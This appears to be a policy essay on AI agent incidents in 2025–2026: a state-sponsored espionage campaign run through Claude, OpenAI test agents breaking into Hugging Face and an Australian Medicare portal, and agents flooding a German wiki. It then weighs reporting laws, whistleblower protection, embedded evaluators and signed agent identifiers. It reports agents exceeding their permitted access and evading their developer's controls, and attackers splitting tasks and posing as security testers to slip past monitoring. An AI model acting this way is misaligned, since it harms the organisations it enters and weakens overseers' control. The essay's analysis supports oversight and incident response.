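Anthropic, the developer of Claude, detected an espionage campaign that used the model. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after first noticing it. Anthropic gave no date for the group's first request, so outsiders can't calculate how long the campaign went unnoticed. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack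 eventually triggered detection, which suggests that it missed the early stages.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, was the first to detect the attack on its systems. It announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. The companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

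OpenAI could have found the problem sooner. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test but advised that the test could continue. Another alert on 5 July revealed a serious breach of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

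The Medicare case took much longer. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, the agent entered a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the entry by 12 August, after the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

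The email came 83 days after the entry. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the entry and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Some accounts imply 84 days because they combine the American date of the entry, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. OpenAI attributed the delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

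OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it lay unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia told Australia's digital intelligence agency on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the entry without the email.

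Testing by outside organisations led to more incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google later disclosed similar entries during tests. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that Irregular, a security testing company, hosted the environment in which Anthropic's Claude had internet access by mistake. In one test, the invented target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model entered the real website. OpenAI has described a similar fault in tests that Irregular ran on its models. OpenAI also reported incidents in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the tests realistic.

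In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters found that OpenAI officials already knew about the episode and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the posts were not a security incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

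None of these accounts describes a regulator finding an incident. The Australian government learned of the Medicare entry from the company whose agent was responsible, and only because that company had reviewed its logs after a different victim complained.

### What a developer can see

An agent consists of a model and the tools it operates, such as a web browser. The model writes an instruction for a tool, known as a tool call. Other software carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The developer's view depends on where the model and the tools run:

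| Record | Developer's own tests | Hosted model with the customer's tools | Model on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using it | Staff and project | Account, payment and connection details | Nothing |
| Prompts and answers | All | All, unless a contract limits storage | Nothing |
| Tool calls | All | All that the model writes | Nothing |
| What the tools did | All, if the developer logs it | Only what the customer's software sends back | Nothing |

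The records of a hosted model's use are detailed, but single entries can look innocent. In the espionage campaign, the operators divided each attack into small technical tasks and claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Such firms send very similar requests every day. The attack stood out when Anthropic looked at an account's requests together, much as Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders did once investigators grouped them by trader. At the campaign's peak, the operators made several requests a second, far faster than a person could.

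An attacker who knows this can work more slowly or divide the work among several accounts. Using several developers' models would help even more, because each developer sees only its own part. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. It does not report how many lawful security testers its detection software flagged, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Closer monitoring also means a company reads more of its customers' work, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't store their prompts.

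If a user downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer has no log to search and no account to close. Investigators then have to rely on records from the victim, internet providers and, if the user rented the machines, the cloud provider. A group that loses its Claude accounts could switch to a downloaded model, although it would usually be weaker.

A developer has the most information about a model's activity when it runs the tests itself, because it owns the machines and all the logs. Yet the Hugging Face and Medicare cases both happened during such tests. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards in its cybersecurity tests to measure what the models could do. It now says that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It was therefore watching its customers more closely than its own experimental models. A developer can avoid this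 by using a monitor that only raises an alarm, which doesn't limit what the model can do in the test.

OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian hearing in October that this had allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is the company's own account of one case.

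Searching old logs is slower. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. According to Information Age, the review covers 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by the October hearing. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar entries into Australian government websites. Outsiders cannot easily check either company's search.

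### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The term covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
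- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act will use a similar definition from January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for meeting the Act's general duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code, including the safety chapter, which has applied since August 2025.

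All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. The last column counts from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI can have learned of the Medicare entry:

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a Medicare report |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| EU code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 27 August |
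| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 27 August |
| EU AI Act itself | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| What OpenAI did | | 10 September |

OpenAI's email would have missed every fixed deadline by at least two weeks, but the case probably didn't trigger most of these duties. Nobody died or was hurt. California's law also concerns a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this agent got around an Australian agency's controls. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer because the agents evaded OpenAI's own controls. California would still have to show that they had used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

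The EU's five-day limit fits the Medicare case best. An agent that enters a government server and retrieves internal files has caused a cybersecurity breach, though a company could argue that the breach was not serious. It could also argue that the Act did not apply because the model was an internal one that it never meant to sell in the EU. The wiki posts are harder to classify. The Next Web points out that they match none of the code's categories cleanly, since they caused neither a clear security breach nor measurable harm.

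Even if OpenAI had met these deadlines, Australia might not have been told. The reports go to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and none of these rules requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent entered. The rules also don't address the first 54 days, because a developer that doesn't check its logs has nothing to report. A duty to monitor tests would have helped more in this case than a shorter deadline.

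Critics of short deadlines can point to OpenAI's email, which said the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a 28 September statement, excerpted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials. The email was wrong after at least 29 days of checking, so a report written after three days might have contained more mistakes. But with an earlier report, the recipient could have taken the portal offline a month sooner and searched its own logs. The EU code allows for incomplete early information through a short first report followed by updates. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

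OpenAI published its own disclosure rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. They define misalignment as model behaviour that departs from the model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. An entry like the one at Medicare could therefore fall into the category without a deadline. OpenAI itself decides which category a case belongs to.

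The Australian government intended to introduce a stricter AI bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The government wanted to hold developers responsible for what their agents do and to increase penalties. Officials privately thought OpenAI had probably not broken existing Australian law. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

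A broad duty would also create work for the people who receive the reports. OpenAI alone has sent notices to more than 100 organisations. If governments required a report for every unexpected request an agent made to a website, officials could overlook an important one among thousands. Services Australia overlooked a single email for a day and a half. A duty limited to cases in which an agent gets past an access control would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents but exclude most harmless unexpected requests. Governments would also need to publish an address that someone checks at night and at weekends.

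### Protecting employees who report

Employees sometimes know about an incident long before the public does. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents using the internet against the rules almost eight weeks before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, and officials knew about the wiki posts before outside researchers described them. An employee who could safely report such things might have revealed them sooner.

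SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The protection excludes contractors and may exclude an engineer who notices something odd in a server log. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

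California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law. It would probably protect someone who reported an intrusion, but it may not cover reports about posts on a wiki that anyone can edit, because those posts may not be illegal. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would extend federal protection to contractors as well as employees.

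Whistleblowers can report only what they know. In the Medicare case, nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the entry until the August review, so an employee's report could have shortened the delay by at most 29 days. Staff may also keep quiet because they own shares in the company. SB 53 protects their jobs but offers no reward, unlike the American programme for reporting securities fraud.

Companies reasonably worry that an employee who goes to the press with details of an intrusion may reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed yet. A confidential channel to a government office with technical staff reduces this risk, and the office could contact the victim itself. The office would also have to sort real incidents from misunderstandings, because an employee who sees one alarming log may not know that the agent was attacking a practice target.

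### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

The Hugging Face case shows what such evaluators could add. After the incident, OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warning signs in May and June. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had set the terms and that the reviewers spent only a few days on site. An evaluator who had worked there since the spring could have seen the June alert and questioned the decision to let the test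 continue.

Evaluators would still depend on the company's software to choose which runs to examine. Checking a billion training and test runs at one minute each would take one person more than 8,000 working years. They could use a program to select suspicious runs, but if it wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, they would have 100,000 false alarms to read. They could contribute more by testing the monitoring itself, for example by planting staged violations among the runs and measuring how many it detected. They could also follow up on alerts that staff had closed.

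Keeping evaluators independent is harder. A company that invites evaluators can limit what they see, stop them from publishing or end the arrangement. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, and after a year in the same office they may start to share the company's view of what counts as normal. A law could reduce these pressures by giving evaluators access to all logs and requiring them to report certain incidents directly to a regulator. Companies would then worry more about leaks of trade secrets, especially if an evaluator worked for several competitors.

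Outside expertise is also scarce and doesn't guarantee safe testing. Specialists set up Irregular's test environment, but its faults let models reach real organisations. In response to its own incidents, Anthropic called for shared standards on how companies build and secure such environments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Evaluators at a few large companies would also have no view of downloaded models, or of developers that never agreed to admit them.

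### Identifiers for agents

An agent's requests could also identify the company that developed it. The developer would digitally sign the requests with a secret key, and the website would check the signature against a public key that the developer had published. A forger without the secret key couldn't produce a valid signature. The requests could also include a contact address and a code for the particular run, so that the developer could find the matching log without revealing the customer's name to the website. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025, so the basic technology works.

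With such a signature, Services Australia could have used its own logs to connect the entry on 19 June to OpenAI. The agency would still have had to notice that something was wrong, but it could then have called OpenAI at once. At Hugging Face, investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, which helped confirm the connection on 20 July. A signature with a contact address would have made that clue much easier to use.

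The method is weakest against an agent that finds an unexpected route to the internet, because a developer would normally add the signature where traffic is meant to leave its network. OpenAI's agents also collected some Australian statistics through other companies' browsing and download services. A website accessed this way would receive the identity of the service, unless the service passed on the agent's signature.

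Criminals and spies would leave the identifier out. The operators in the espionage campaign ran Claude through their own software and chose which requests to send to their targets, so they could have removed any label. A website that refused unsigned requests would also turn away ordinary people whose browsers don't sign anything. Asking everyone to prove that they are human, or to identify their software, would end much anonymous use of the internet. It would also give power to whoever decides which signatures to trust, and sites that accept agents from OpenAI and Google might shut out those of a small developer.

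Identifiers would therefore help mainly with developers who want to be identified when something goes wrong. All the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases belonged to such a developer, according to its later statements. In those cases the useful record already existed, and with a signature the victim would have known whom to ask for it.
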